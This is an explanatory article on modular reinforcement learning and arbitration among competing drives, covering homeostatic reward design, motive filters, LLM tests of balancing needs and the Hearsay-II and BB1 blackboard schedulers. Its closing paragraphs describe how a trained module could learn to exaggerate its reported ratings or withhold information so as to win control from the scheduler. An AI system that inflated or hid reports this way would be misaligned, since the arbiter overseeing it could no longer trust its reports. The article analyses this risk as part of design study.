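# Arbitration among competing drives as a design for machine motivation

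## What the design is and the problem it addresses

Arbitration among competing drives is a way to build motivation into a robot, a simulated animal or a software agent. The system has several drives rather than a single goal. Each drive, such as keeping the battery charged or avoiding obstacles, belongs to a separate module that proposes actions for the whole system. A higher-level controller, the arbiter, follows an arbitration rule to turn these proposals into the one action that the system performs. Much of the work on the design uses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour from numerical rewards, and is called modular reinforcement learning. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) lists applications to eye-movement scheduling, robot control, maintenance planning in the petroleum industry and interactive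 storytelling.

The design addresses the problem of action selection, which *Modelling natural action selection* (Prescott, Bryson and Seth, 2007) defines as the task of resolving conflicts between competing behavioural alternatives. *Computational mechanisms for action selection* (Tyrrell, 1993) gives the example of a zebra that is short of food and water while a predator lurks nearby. The zebra can graze, head for the water hole, or stand still so that the predator does not notice it, but it cannot do all three at once.

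Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes action selection from the easier problem of finding good actions for a single goal. In action selection, as he uses the term, the goals run in parallel and mostly interfere with one another. Many never finish, since a full battery, for example, will run down again. A good solution usually satisfies each goal only in part.

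Prescott and colleagues point out that an animal might change from one pattern of behaviour to another without any identifiable internal switch acting as an arbiter. They also cite four conditions for calling a part of the brain an action-selection mechanism. It must receive information about the body and the surroundings, compute how urgent each available action is, use that urgency to resolve conflicts, and let the winning action through while blocking the others. Many neuroscientists think that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the vertebrate brain, meet these conditions. In the engineered design, by contrast, the modules often compute the urgency and the arbiter only compares or combines the results.

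### States, actions, rewards and Q-values

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, set out the vocabulary that most of this literature uses. In their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, time runs in discrete steps. At each step the learner receives a *state*, a description of its situation, and picks an *action*. One step later it receives a *reward*, a single number, and a new state. Their example is an office robot that collects empty soda cans. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the charge is low it can also return to base to recharge. Each can brings a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue the robot, the reward is −3.

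The learner tries to maximise its total reward over the future, with later rewards counting for less. If R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on are the rewards that follow the present step, the total is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives at the third step adds 8.1 to the total. With γ = 0.5 it adds only 2.5, and with γ = 0 the learner ignores everything after the next step.

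A *policy* is a way of choosing actions in each state. A *Q-value*, written Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward a learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows a given policy from then on. A learner with the correct Q-values for the best policy needs no further planning, because it can take the action with the highest Q-value in each state. The words "from then on" need more care in a modular system than in a single learner, because no module alone controls what the system does next.

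### A delivery robot with three modules

Suppose a robot carries parcels through a building. Its Delivery module receives rewards when parcels arrive, its Recharge module when the battery is full, and its Caution module when the robot avoids collisions. At one point the battery is getting low and the corridor ahead is crowded. The robot can deliver, recharge or wait, and each module has a Q-value for each action. The Q-values in this example are invented.

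| Module | Deliver | Recharge | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Recharge | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Caution | 0 | 4 | 8 |

Recharging has a value of 7 in the first row, even though it delivers nothing, because the parcel can still arrive afterwards. If the Delivery module's discount factor is 0.9, a reward of 10 that comes three steps late counts for about 7.3.

Each module rates a different action highest, so the robot cannot satisfy them all. The table alone does not determine what it should do, and different arbitration rules lead to different actions. A 10 in the Delivery row does not obviously outweigh an 8 in the Caution row, because each row is in the units of a different reward.

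Seth and Bryson (2009), in *Natural action selection, modeling*, divide the problem into what counts as an action and how the system selects among actions. They note that selection can take place at several levels, from choosing between eating and resting down to choosing a grip on a cup. The actions in the table, such as "Deliver", are near the top of this range, so some other part of the robot must turn them into wheel movements.

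One pass through the system goes as follows.

1. Each module observes the state, or the part of it that bears on its drive. Recharge may need only the battery level and the direction of the charger.
2. Each module sends a proposal to the arbiter. Here the proposal is a row of three Q-values. In other systems it is a single action, an action with a strength, or a ranking.
3. The arbiter applies its rule and selects one action.
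4. The robot performs the action and the state changes.
5. Each module observes the action, the new state and its own reward, and corrects its Q-values. In some designs the arbiter learns at this point too.

The loop then repeats, whether or not any module has reached its goal. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes the version in which each module sends a central arbitrator a full row of Q-values based on its own reward function.

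Q-learning is a common method for the fifth step. After action a in state s leads to reward r and new state s′, the learner moves its estimate Q(s, a) part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, b), where the maximum is over the actions b available in s′. A module can learn even when the arbiter doesn't select its proposal. For example, if the robot waits, the Delivery module receives no reward for a parcel and updates its estimate for waiting based on what followed.

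### How it differs from similar designs

A single learner can also have several needs. The designer combines them into one reward, as in the can-collecting robot, where the penalty for a rescue equals the reward for three cans. The designer has thus settled the conflict between collecting cans and conserving power before the robot makes any choice. In a modular system the rewards stay separate, and the arbiter settles the conflict when it chooses an action.

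Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, built both versions of the same simulated agent. It moved about a grid that held four resources, and it had four internal levels, comparable to hydration or blood sugar, which sank a little at every step. Each level hᵢ had a set-point h*ᵢ of 5. The single learner's reward at each step was the fall in

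D = √( Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|⁴ )

where the sum runs over all four levels. In the modular agent, each of four modules used the same formula with only its own level in it. The difference is larger than it looks. Because all four deviations stand under one root, the single learner's reward for a drink depends on how hungry it is. A thirst module's reward depends on water alone. To choose a move, the modular agent added up the four modules' Q-values for each direction and took the highest total.

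Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters. The modular one reached stable levels sooner and did well with almost no random exploratory moves, whereas the single learner improved as it got more of them. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module explores without needing random moves, because the other modules keep taking the agent to states that the module's own preferences would not lead to. Halfway through the 30,000 steps, the researchers fixed one level at 20, a value new to both agents. The single learner's control of the other three levels got worse and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent's remained stable. This was a toy environment, and all four needs had the same set-point and starting level, so the result may not carry over to needs of unequal importance.

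Researchers disagree about whether one reward can express every goal. Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis is that all goals and purposes come down to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) rejects the hypothesis because of the form goals take. An animal's temperature, for example, is a constraint to satisfy, and more warmth is not always better. The paper concedes that having several drives is no argument against the hypothesis, since a fixed formula such as D collapses them into one number. If that is right, the case for modules has to rest on what a system gains by keeping its drives separate, not on how many it has. The grid-world experiment bears on this, since both agents pursued the same four set-points.

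Some systems are structured like this design but have no separate drives. *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a controller with four parts, for stabilising, avoiding, approaching and exploring. Each part proposes a movement and a priority, and an arbiter averages the movements, giving more weight to those with higher priority. But training adjusts the whole network to reduce one total loss, or measure of error, so the avoiding part has no reward of its own for avoiding anything. *Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes skill modules that hold only a policy, trained earlier under a reward function that the new system has no access to. Such a module contributes expertise by recommending actions, but it has no reward of its own that depends on the outcome.

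If two specialists work towards the same objective but favour different actions, more information could in principle settle which action is better. Delivery and Caution have different objectives, so they would still favour different actions even if both predicted the future perfectly.

A team of robots is a different case, because each robot has its own body and several can act at once. Simpkins and Isbell distinguish such teams from their own subject, a single agent whose learning modules jointly choose a single action. A system can combine both arrangements. In the robot swarm of *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (2026), each robot contains several learners, one for each spatial feature, and a fusion mechanism merges their preferred actions into one. The learners inside a robot share the reward from the merged action, so they are closer to specialists than to rivals.

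### What designers hope to gain

The simplest reason to split a learner into modules is that each module may have less to learn. Simpkins and Isbell use a simulated rabbit on a grid of 25 squares, which must find food and avoid a wolf. The rabbit, food and wolf can each be on any square, so a single learner faces 25³ = 15,625 states. A food module can ignore the wolf and a wolf module can ignore the food, so each faces only 25² = 625. This saving depends on each module ignoring one of the three positions, so it does not explain the grid-world result of Dulberg and colleagues, whose modules all received the same full input as the single learner.

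Designers also want the system to respond quickly to urgent needs. Every module runs at every step, so a need that becomes urgent can win control at the next step, without waiting for the current task to end. Humphrys tested several arbitration methods on a simulated house robot that had to clean up dirt, watch strangers, keep out of the family's way, put out fires and return to its plug. He first wrote a strict program by hand, in which fire always came before people and people before dirt. It scored 8.612 points per 100 steps. A system of five modules, with a switch that learned which module should control the robot, scored 13.641. Humphrys attributes the difficulty of programming the task by hand to the need to interleave goals. A single learner scored 6.285, but that score is weak evidence of what single learners can do at their best, because this one had to estimate values for 10.8 million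 combinations of state and action with small neural networks and did not have time to experience every state.

The hope most relevant to motivation is that nobody will need to write one complete goal. For the single learner, Humphrys had to score everything on one scale: 5 points for putting out a fire, 1 for picking up dirt, 0.1 for arriving at the plug, and minus 1 for getting in the way of the family. He also once accidentally wrote a reward function under which the best behaviour was to jump in and out of the plug without stopping. A module's reward is much easier to write. For example, the recharging module in the five-module system received 1 for arriving at the plug and 0 otherwise.

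Humphrys's experiments still used the complete goal. In the five-module system, the switch learned from it. In other versions, the arbiter used only strengths that came from the modules' own rewards, and the relative sizes of those rewards affected which module won. Humphrys found good sizes with a genetic algorithm, a search that breeds and tests many candidate combinations. It ranked the candidates by the same overall points score, so the search still depended on the complete goal.

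The reward sizes that the search found also varied with the arbitration rule. Under one rule the best combination gave the recharging module a reward of 0.01, and under another 0.41, while the dirt module's reward was 0.93 both times. Chance in the search may account for some of the gap, but a module's influence on behaviour still depends on the rule as well as on its reward. In the delivery robot's table, which involves no learning, changing the rule can change the action even when every module stays the same.

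Scheutz notes in *Affective Action Selection and Behavior Arbitration for Autonomous Robots* that many schemes do not represent the procedure for switching between behaviours inside the agent's architecture, so the agent cannot modify it. Simpkins and Isbell instead give the arbiter its own reward, which represents the agent's overall goal. An arbiter that merely compares or adds numbers has no such explicit goal, yet its rule still decides what the robot does whenever its modules disagree. The design therefore raises the question of how far that rule is itself the system's goal.

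## How a module gets a drive and states its case

An arbiter can use only what the modules send it, and what a module can send depends partly on where its drive comes from. Many designers have borrowed drives from biology. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* notes that classical theories of motivation trace motivated behaviour to homeostasis, the process by which an animal keeps internal states, such as its temperature, within a narrow range.

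### Keeping a variable near a set-point

A homeostatic module has a level h, a set-point h* and a drive D that measures the distance between them. In the modules that Dulberg and colleagues built, the drive comes down to a square:

D(h) = (h* − h)²

The module's reward at each step is the fall in D. Suppose the set-point is 5 and a drink raises the water level by 0.5.

| Level before | Level after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
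|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 16 | 12.25 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| 4.5 | 5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The same drink brings fifteen times as much reward at level 1 as at level 4.5, and it brings a penalty once the level has reached the set-point. For very small drinks, the reward is proportional to the distance from the set-point, so a module twice as far away gets twice the reward from the same drink.

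Squaring also favours balance between needs. If food and water are both 4 units below their set-points and the agent can obtain two units in total, two units of water reduce the total drive by 12, while one unit of each reduces it by 14. A linear reward does not favour balance. *Efficient Concept Formation in Large State Spaces* describes a simulated animal whose needs range from 0 (death) to 1 (full satisfaction), and whose reward for each need is the change in its level. A unit of food then earns the same reward whether the animal is starving or nearly full, so any urgency must come from elsewhere in the system.

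In *The Impact of Durative State on Action Selection*, Bryson (2008) uses thresholds to determine when a drive is urgent. Each drive has a level that rises with time and falls when the agent satisfies the drive, for example by eating or grooming. The drive switches on when its level passes an upper threshold and stays on until the level drops below a lower one. Without the gap between the thresholds, the agent would dither, eating just enough for thirst to seem more important and then drinking just enough for hunger to return. The rest of her system uses only whether a drive is on or off, so it cannot distinguish mild from severe hunger.

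### A reward function of the module's own

Many drives have no set-point. The delivery robot's Delivery module receives a reward for every parcel, and an additional parcel never becomes harmful. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* uses a general form in which each module has its own state description, reward function and discount factor. All modules share one set of actions because they share one body.

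The discount factor is therefore part of the drive, because two modules with identical rewards will produce different values if one discounts the future more steeply. The same model also lets one module apply to several objects at once. If five obstacles are nearby, the avoidance module contributes five sets of values, one for each obstacle's position, so its influence can grow with the number of obstacles even though its reward function stays the same.

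A module's reward can also depend on the state of the body. Rats normally avoid very salty food but seek salt after a diet low in sodium. *Neural Networks With Motivation* represents this by multiplying the physical reward r by a motivation μ, which is −1 for a rat with enough sodium and +1 for one that lacks it. If μ scales the reward during learning, a change in need affects behaviour only after the animal has new experience. *Reward Bases* instead stores a separate value for each type of reward and weights these values by current needs when the animal chooses, so a sudden lack of salt can change behaviour at once.

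### Motives that appear when a condition is met

Other motives arise only when something happens. If a visitor falls over in the corridor, the delivery robot should acquire the goal of getting help. The philosopher Aaron Sloman and his student Luc Beaudoin developed an account of such motives in the 1980s and 1990s. One of their examples was a robot nursemaid that looks after robot babies in a nursery where the babies can fall into ditches.

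In this account, a *motive generator* is a process that checks for a condition and creates a motive when the condition holds. One generator might respond to a baby near a ditch and another to a baby with a low battery. Generators run in parallel with deliberate thought. Each motive is an explicit goal, such as "move this baby away from the ditch", which the system can assess, postpone or reject.

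Assessing a motive takes time, and the part of the system that plans and decides can handle only a few things at once. If every new motive interrupted it, it would never complete a plan. Sloman and Beaudoin therefore placed a filter between this part and the generators. Each motive has an *insistence*, which is its power to attract attention, and only motives whose insistence exceeds the filter's threshold get through. The threshold can rise when the current task is delicate. Suppose it is 3 when the delivery robot is idle and 6 when it is crossing a crowded corridor. A motive to pick up a dropped leaflet, with an insistence of 4, would interrupt the idle robot but not the busy one.

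A motive's insistence differs from its importance. Working out how important a motive is would use the same limited capacity that the filter protects, so the system has to set insistence by quick, rough rules. The filter will therefore sometimes let a trivial motive through and block a serious one. A motive that passes the filter gets only attention, and deliberate thought may still postpone it, in which case it can return and interrupt again. Sloman used such repeated interruptions to explain some emotional states, in which a person cannot stop thinking about something.

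Bryson's system checks every top-level goal many times a second, without a filter of this type, and below that level it checks only the steps of the current plan. The designer protects the current plan by putting only goals that are worth an interruption at the top level. Bryson also let a high-priority goal have a limited frequency, so that a robot could look for obstacles often and still do other things, but she found such frequencies hard to set for anything longer than a single act. She mentions an early architecture by Sloman and Monica Croucher only as one of several elaborate proposals that nobody had yet built, so the filter has much less experimental support than homeostatic drives.

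### What a module can send

A module has to express its claim in a form the arbiter can use, whatever the source of its drive. In the delivery robot's table, the Delivery module had values of 10 for delivering, 7 for recharging and 3 for waiting. For the same three actions, the Recharge module had values of 1, 6 and 5, and the Caution module had 0, 4 and 8.

| Proposal | What Delivery sends | What the arbiter can work out | What it cannot work out |
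|---|---|---|---|
| Bare action | Deliver | Which action most modules put first | Whether a module would accept anything else |
| Action with a strength | Deliver, 7 | Which module makes the largest claim | Whether a module would accept anything else |
| Ranking | Deliver, Recharge, Wait | Which actions no module puts last | How much worse a second choice is than a first |
| Value for every action | 10, 7, 3 | What each module would lose by a compromise, in its own units | Whether the modules' units match |

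If each module sends only its preferred action, the arbiter receives one vote each for "Deliver", "Recharge" and "Wait". The messages don't show that recharging is a reasonable second choice for both Delivery and Caution. These two modules would send the same messages if they valued recharging at 0 instead of 7 and 4, so no arbitration rule can identify the compromise from the messages alone.

When actions are numbers, such as steering angles, the arbiter can average them, but the average may suit no module. If one module proposes passing an obstacle on the left and another on the right, the average leads straight into the obstacle.

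A strength helps the arbiter choose between modules, but its meaning depends on how the module calculates it. If it is the value of the module's highest-valued action, the strengths are 10, 6 and 8, and Delivery has the largest. If it is the difference in value between the module's best and worst actions, the strengths are 7, 5 and 8, and Caution has the largest. Neither measure gives the arbiter any information about the modules' second choices.

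Rankings show that recharging is the compromise, because two of the three modules rank it above delivering and two rank it above waiting. But suppose recharging meant driving through the crowd and a probable collision, so that Caution's value for it was 0.1 instead of 4. Caution's ranking would stay the same, but a full row of values would show the difference, and an arbiter that added up the values would switch from recharging to waiting. However, a large value can come from a large need, a large reward scale or an exaggerated claim, and the numbers alone don't distinguish them.

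Some modules have no values to send. In *Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning*, a module can be a set of written rules, a skill learned elsewhere or a database of past episodes, and each one sends a probability for every action. A rule might set the probability of moving forward to 0 when there is lava ahead. Probabilities convey more than a ranking, but each module's probabilities add up to 1, so they do not show which module has the most at stake, and the arbiter has to learn how much weight to give each one. In four simulated environments, an arbiter that blended the modules' probabilities needed less experience to learn than the systems it was compared with. Training was noisier with an arbiter that handed control to a single module at each step.

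### One network against four

In the grid-world experiment of Dulberg and colleagues, each module's proposal was also a set of values, one for every action. The experiment compared one deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values, with a group of four such networks. Each of the four resources was most plentiful around its own spot on the grid and never ran out. The agent saw the amounts in the nine squares around it, along with its four internal levels. These levels began at 0.5, far below the set-point of 5, and each fell by 0.004 per step. An agent that stayed at the best spot for water would keep its water level up while the other three levels sank.

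The researchers first tuned the single network, which performed best with a discount factor of 0.5. They then gave the modular agent the same discount factor, so any advantage from this choice should have gone to the single network.

In the test of exploration, both agents started with entirely random moves, and the share of random moves then fell to 1 per cent over a period of between one and 10,000 steps. The single network did better with longer periods of random movement. The modular agent needed only a one-step period to match or beat the best single networks. This is the paper's strongest result because it held across the whole range of settings. The proposed explanation, that the modules lead one another to unfamiliar places, is still a hypothesis.

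The modular agent reached stable levels sooner than the single network, which is the paper's evidence on sample efficiency (how much experience an agent needs). In that comparison, randomness fell over 5,000 steps, and the single network overshot the set-points before settling.

The robustness result is harder to interpret. The level that the researchers fixed at 20 halfway through training was 15 above its set-point, and a deviation that large dominates the single network's combined reward. Suppose the water level then rises from 4 to 4.5 while the other two free levels are at their set-points. The water module still receives a reward of 0.75, but the single network receives only about 0.002. It may therefore have lost control of the remaining levels because its reward for controlling them had almost vanished, rather than because it was a single network. Giving a single network the sum of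 the four modules' rewards would help separate these explanations. In the modular agent's favour, its other three modules also received the unfamiliar value of 20 as an input and coped with it.

The later journal version, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), repeated the comparison in various environments, some of which changed over time. It reports that modular agents remained robust and kept their levels stable as the number of conflicting needs grew. It attributes these advantages to exploration and to more efficient internal representations.

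These small worlds leave out much of what makes competing drives difficult. In the 2022 version, each resource affected only one level, so food never made the agent thirsty. Nothing could kill the agent, and mistakes only wasted time. With a discount factor of 0.5, a reward ten steps away counted for about 0.1 per cent of its full value, so the agent hardly had to plan. Dulberg and colleagues predict that modules will bring greater benefits in richer environments. The benefits could also shrink, since adding up values may work poorly when neglecting one need can be fatal.

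### Language models with two needs

Other researchers have tested whether large language models can balance several needs without a separate module for each. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) argues that AI safety tests have neglected homeostasis and diminishing returns, and introduces grid worlds to measure them. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) replaced the grid with text versions of the tasks and tested GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku in runs of 100 steps. At each step, the model received its current levels and rewards and replied with the amounts it would consume.

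Both models mostly kept the level close to its target when there was one need, but with two they often drove one level far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept the first level within a few units of its target of 100 but consumed more and more for the second, up to 325 units in a step, and that level finished 10,978 above its target. The two needs were independent and the supply was unlimited, so the model never had to sacrifice one for the other. When a level was too high, it only had to reply with a zero and wait, as both models had done with one need.

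A second task did put two goals in conflict. The model could harvest ten units per step, divided between the goals, and each additional unit for the same goal earned less than the one before. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku split the units evenly at the fourth step, but from the eleventh it gave all ten to the first goal, and the final totals were 1,076 and 154. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta) reports that a hint that balance was beneficial improved results notably, but some runs still failed, and models that had begun to fail usually did not recover.

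Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several possible explanations. The models may copy the pattern of their own recent replies instead of responding to the current levels. Their training may also have added different rewards linearly, which, as with the linear drive, gives no reason to prefer balance. The experiments do not test these explanations against one another. The paper shows selected runs and gives no overall failure rate, and both models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the much stronger models released since.

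The experiments also had no modular agent for comparison. In such an agent, a homeostatic module for the second need would have assigned a growing penalty to every extra unit, and an arbiter that added up the modules' values would necessarily have included that penalty in its total. The language models received such penalties too, as text after each step, but nothing in their design required them to take the penalties into account.

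## Blackboard systems: a shared workspace and a scheduler

In the systems described so far, each module sends its proposal straight to the arbiter. In a blackboard system, modules post partial results to a shared database, the blackboard, for other modules to use, and a scheduler decides which module runs next. *The First Workshop on Blackboard Systems*, by Dodhiawala, Jagannathan and colleagues, traces all later versions to Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition program that researchers at Carnegie-Mellon University built in the 1970s. Hearsay-II answered spoken questions about a collection of computer-science abstracts and had a vocabulary of 1,011 words.

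### The parts of Hearsay-II

Speech is hard to recognise because the same stretch of sound often fits several words. In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues give the example of a listener who cannot tell whether someone said "tell Bob rings" or "till Bob brings". Hearsay-II therefore keeps many guesses, called hypotheses, and tries to combine them into a sentence that fits the whole recording.

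The blackboard arranges these hypotheses in levels, from short segments of sound through syllables, words and word sequences up to phrases. A hypothesis at the word level might be that "any" was spoken from 0.24 to 0.49 seconds. It has a credibility rating between 0 and 100 and links to the hypotheses that support it. Rival hypotheses about the same stretch of sound can stay on the blackboard together.

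The programs that create and change hypotheses are called *knowledge sources*. Each has a condition, which specifies when it can contribute, and an action, which makes the contribution. For example, one knowledge source responds to new syllables by adding words that contain them. Another uses the grammar to predict which words could come before or after a phrase, and a third compares the predicted words with the sound. Erman and Lesser (1975), in *A Multi-Level Organization for Problem Solving Using Many, Diverse, Cooperating Sources*, assume that every knowledge source is incomplete and makes mistakes, which the others will correct. Yet knowledge sources affect one another only through the blackboard. None of them calls another or contains information about which others exist.

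The system repeats the following cycle.

1. The scheduler calculates a priority for everything in the queue and runs the item with the highest priority.
2. If the item is a condition program, it searches the blackboard for a situation in which its knowledge source can contribute. If it finds one, it adds an action to the queue, with a description of the hypotheses that triggered the action and the changes the action will probably make.
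3. If the item is an action, it adds or changes hypotheses.
4. A monitor detects the changes and queues the condition programs that respond to changes of that kind.

The scheduler works much like an arbiter, except that it selects the next step of a computation rather than a robot's movement. An action's priority is an estimate of how much it will help to recognise the sentence. The estimate takes into account how credible the relevant hypotheses are and how much of the recording they cover. The scheduler has no built-in knowledge of the individual knowledge sources, so it relies on the descriptions that their condition programs supply.

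### One question through several cycles

Erman and colleagues trace how the system processes a 2.25-second recording of the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" The first few steps produced 90 word hypotheses, of which only four were correct: "are", "by", "and" and "Feldman". A knowledge source then looked for words that could stand next to each other and posted four starting points: "are" at the beginning of the recording (rated 97), "and Feldman" at the end (90), "eight" (85) and "Shaw and Marvin" (75).

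The scheduler first tried to extend "are". The grammar allowed 292 words to follow it, and comparison with the sound eliminated 277 of them. The highest-rated remaining word was "Reddy", a researcher's name, at 85, while the correct word, "any", was rated only 65. The resulting phrase "are Reddy" was rated 91, higher than the correct phrase, "are any", at 86.

The scheduler did not extend either phrase immediately, because the ratings of the new words were not high enough. It turned to "and Feldman" and looked for the word before it. "Feigenbaum" ranked highest. Its rating of 80 was lower than that of "Reddy", but it covered a much longer stretch of sound, and the scheduler gives weight to length. The candidates for the next word to the left were "by" (80) and "about" (75). After the system tried several alternatives, a knowledge source put "any" in front of "by Feigenbaum and Feldman". It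 found that "any" was also the last word of "are any" and merged the two phrases into a complete sentence rated 85.

Another knowledge source then removed several dozen hypotheses that were unlikely to lead to anything better. The scheduler still went back to "are Reddy" and extended it to "are Reddy cited by", but the only word the grammar allowed next matched the sound poorly. With no promising alternatives left, the system accepted the correct sentence. "Are Reddy" had started with the higher rating, but it lost because it could not fit into a good interpretation of the whole recording.

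### What the scheduler contributed

Two experiments measured how much the choice of the next action mattered. In the first, the researchers replaced the scheduler's priorities with a fixed routine that ran every condition program, then every action those programs had produced, and then repeated. The share of sentences with at least one wrong word rose from 29 to 48 per cent, and processing took more than twice as long. In the second, they forced the system to work from left to right instead of starting wherever it had the best evidence, and the error rate rose from 33 to 53 per cent. The two experiments used different versions of the system, so their error rates are not comparable with each other.

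These gains depended on accurate ratings. The designers first let the scheduler jump between hypotheses at the lower levels too, but this made the results worse. Even at the word level, a correct word ranked on average between fourth and fifth among about 20 rivals, so the ratings guided the scheduler poorly. In the final version, the system completes each of the lower levels before starting the next, and the scheduler chooses which hypotheses to pursue only once there are word sequences, whose ratings are more reliable.

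Hearsay-II also had a competitor at the same university, HARPY, which ran without interacting specialists. Its designers compiled the grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation rules in advance into a single network of 15,000 nodes, and a simple search found the path that best matched the sound. On the same task, HARPY misunderstood 5 per cent of sentences and Hearsay-II 9 per cent, and HARPY was faster. Hearsay-II's figure comes from fewer than 25 sentences, so it represents about two mistakes. Erman and colleagues also point out that HARPY had better rules for the joins between words and had been tuned much more. They nevertheless conclude that a flexible scheduler is worthwhile mainly when nobody has a good fixed method for the task.

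### A second blackboard for choosing what to do next

Hearsay-II had a few knowledge sources that regulated the others instead of posting guesses about speech, for example by setting how many words to propose in each part of the recording. In the left-to-right experiment, the researchers altered the order of the whole search with a small change to one of these, and did not have to rewrite the program that recognised words.

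Balzer, Erman and colleagues gave scheduling its own blackboard in *Hearsay-III*. Ordinary knowledge sources generate the legal moves, and scheduling knowledge sources decide which to pursue. Barbara Hayes-Roth developed the idea most fully in BB1 (1985), which treats the choice of the next action as a problem for the system to solve while it works on the main one. Control knowledge sources post strategies on a control blackboard, along with *foci*, which are preferences for certain kinds of action. On each cycle, the scheduler rates all pending actions against the active foci and runs the highest-rated one.

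*Integrating Diverse Reasoning Methods in the BB1 Blackboard Control Architecture* (Johnson and Hayes-Roth, 1987) demonstrates this with PROTEAN, a program that works out the three-dimensional shape of proteins. PROTEAN "anchors" a helix by finding where it can lie relative to a reference helix, and "yokes" two anchored helices by applying the constraints between them. By cycle 27 of one run, its plan contained one focus on anchoring and another on yoking.

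| Cycle | Control blackboard | Action the scheduler runs |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Foci on anchoring and yoking | Anchor helix 2 |
| 28–29 | Two new foci appear: reduce the possible positions of helix 2, and get helix 3 anchored | The two control actions that post these foci |
| 30 | All the foci are active | Anchor helix 3 |
| 31 | The focus on helix 3 ends, since it has been met | The control action that ends it |
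| 32 | The focus on helix 2's positions is still active | Reduce the positions of helix 2 |
| 33 | That focus ends too | The control action that ends it |
| 34 | Only the original plan remains | Yoke helices 2 and 3 |

The action with the highest rating at cycle 27 was to yoke helices 2 and 3, but it could not run because helix 3 had no anchor yet. One control knowledge source responded by posting a focus on anchoring helix 3. Another posted the focus on helix 2 because anchoring helix 2 had left too many possible positions to handle. The yoking action could finally run at cycle 32, but the scheduler selected reducing helix 2's positions first. Two cycles later, with that focus gone, it selected yoking. Only the posted preferences changed during these cycles, while the programs that yoke helices and reduce positions stayed the same.

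Control reasoning takes time. Garvey, Cornelius and Hayes-Roth (1987), in *Computational Costs Versus Benefits of Control Reasoning*, gave PROTEAN different amounts and kinds of control knowledge and compared the total time it took to solve its problem, and the components of that time. They found that control reasoning saved more time than it used. Dodhiawala and colleagues call this result conclusive, while Johnson and Hayes-Roth write more cautiously of "current evidence". The result comes from a single application, and the researchers who measured it belonged to the group that built BB1. Participants at the workshop that Dodhiawala and colleagues describe also discussed complaints that blackboard systems were too slow for real-time work, or too slow to be useful at all, and agreed that the field lacked accepted measures of performance.

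Speed matters more when conditions change while the system is computing. Decker, Garvey and colleagues (1992), in *Real-Time Control of Approximate Processing*, added a scheduler that tracks deadlines. If a task is going to be late, the scheduler postpones less critical work or switches the task to a faster, less precise method. They acknowledge that their system did not tightly limit the time spent on control itself.

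### Why the specialists work together

The knowledge sources in Hearsay-II constantly produce conflicting guesses about what someone said. Erman and colleagues define two hypotheses as competitors if they are incompatible interpretations of the same part of the recording, and two actions as competitors if they would probably produce such hypotheses. Competition is therefore between guesses, and a knowledge source loses nothing when the system discards one of its guesses. It may contribute to the winning sentence a moment later.

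The shared blackboard lets the programs working on this task use each other's results. The program that posted "are any" had no information about the phrase growing from the other end of the recording, but its result was available when the two phrases met. One correct fragment can support several larger ones, and if the system fails to build a sentence from one starting point, it may still succeed from another. The blackboard also exposes errors, because other knowledge sources can test any hypothesis against the sound or the grammar.

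A shared workspace also needs a scheduler, because there are always far more possible actions than the system has time to run. The scheduler focuses the work on a few promising phrases. In BB1 this focus is itself recorded on the blackboard, where the system can change it as the situation changes and use it to explain its actions.

### When the specialists have drives

If the delivery robot's modules shared a blackboard, they could all use the same entries about the battery level, the charger's location and the number of people in the corridor. The Recharge module might post a route that the Delivery module also needs. For this kind of information, the architecture would work much as it does in Hearsay-II.

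The scheduler has difficulty rating "deliver" against "recharge". In Hearsay-II, a high priority means that an action will probably help produce the best interpretation of one sentence. The robot has no single solution that delivering and recharging both contribute to. The scheduler can estimate how much each action would advance each drive, but to choose between them it has to act as an arbiter, with a rule for weighing one drive against another.

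A system can have several tasks without having this problem. Decker and colleagues' system tracked a simulated duck, fish and pigeon at the same time, and these tasks competed for computing time. But the designers had written into its overall goal that a duck attacking a fish mattered more than a wandering pigeon, and that the system had to warn the fish within six sensor readings. The scheduler could apply this ranking because none of the tracking programs had a reward of its own.

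Another difference is that Hearsay-II can delete a losing hypothesis, such as "are Reddy", once it has found the right sentence, while a losing drive persists. If the robot delivers a parcel instead of recharging, its need to recharge keeps growing.

Drives also affect how far the scheduler can trust what the modules post. Hearsay-II's scheduler accepts each knowledge source's description of what its action will do, and the knowledge source gains nothing from an error in that description. If the Caution module posts a rating of 90 for "the corridor is blocked" when the evidence supports only 60, however, the scheduler may make the robot wait, and Caution then collects its reward for avoiding collisions. A module with a fixed reporting program would not learn to exaggerate, but training that adjusts a module's postings to increase its own reward will reinforce any exaggeration that wins control.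 The same training could teach a module to leave out information that would help a rival.

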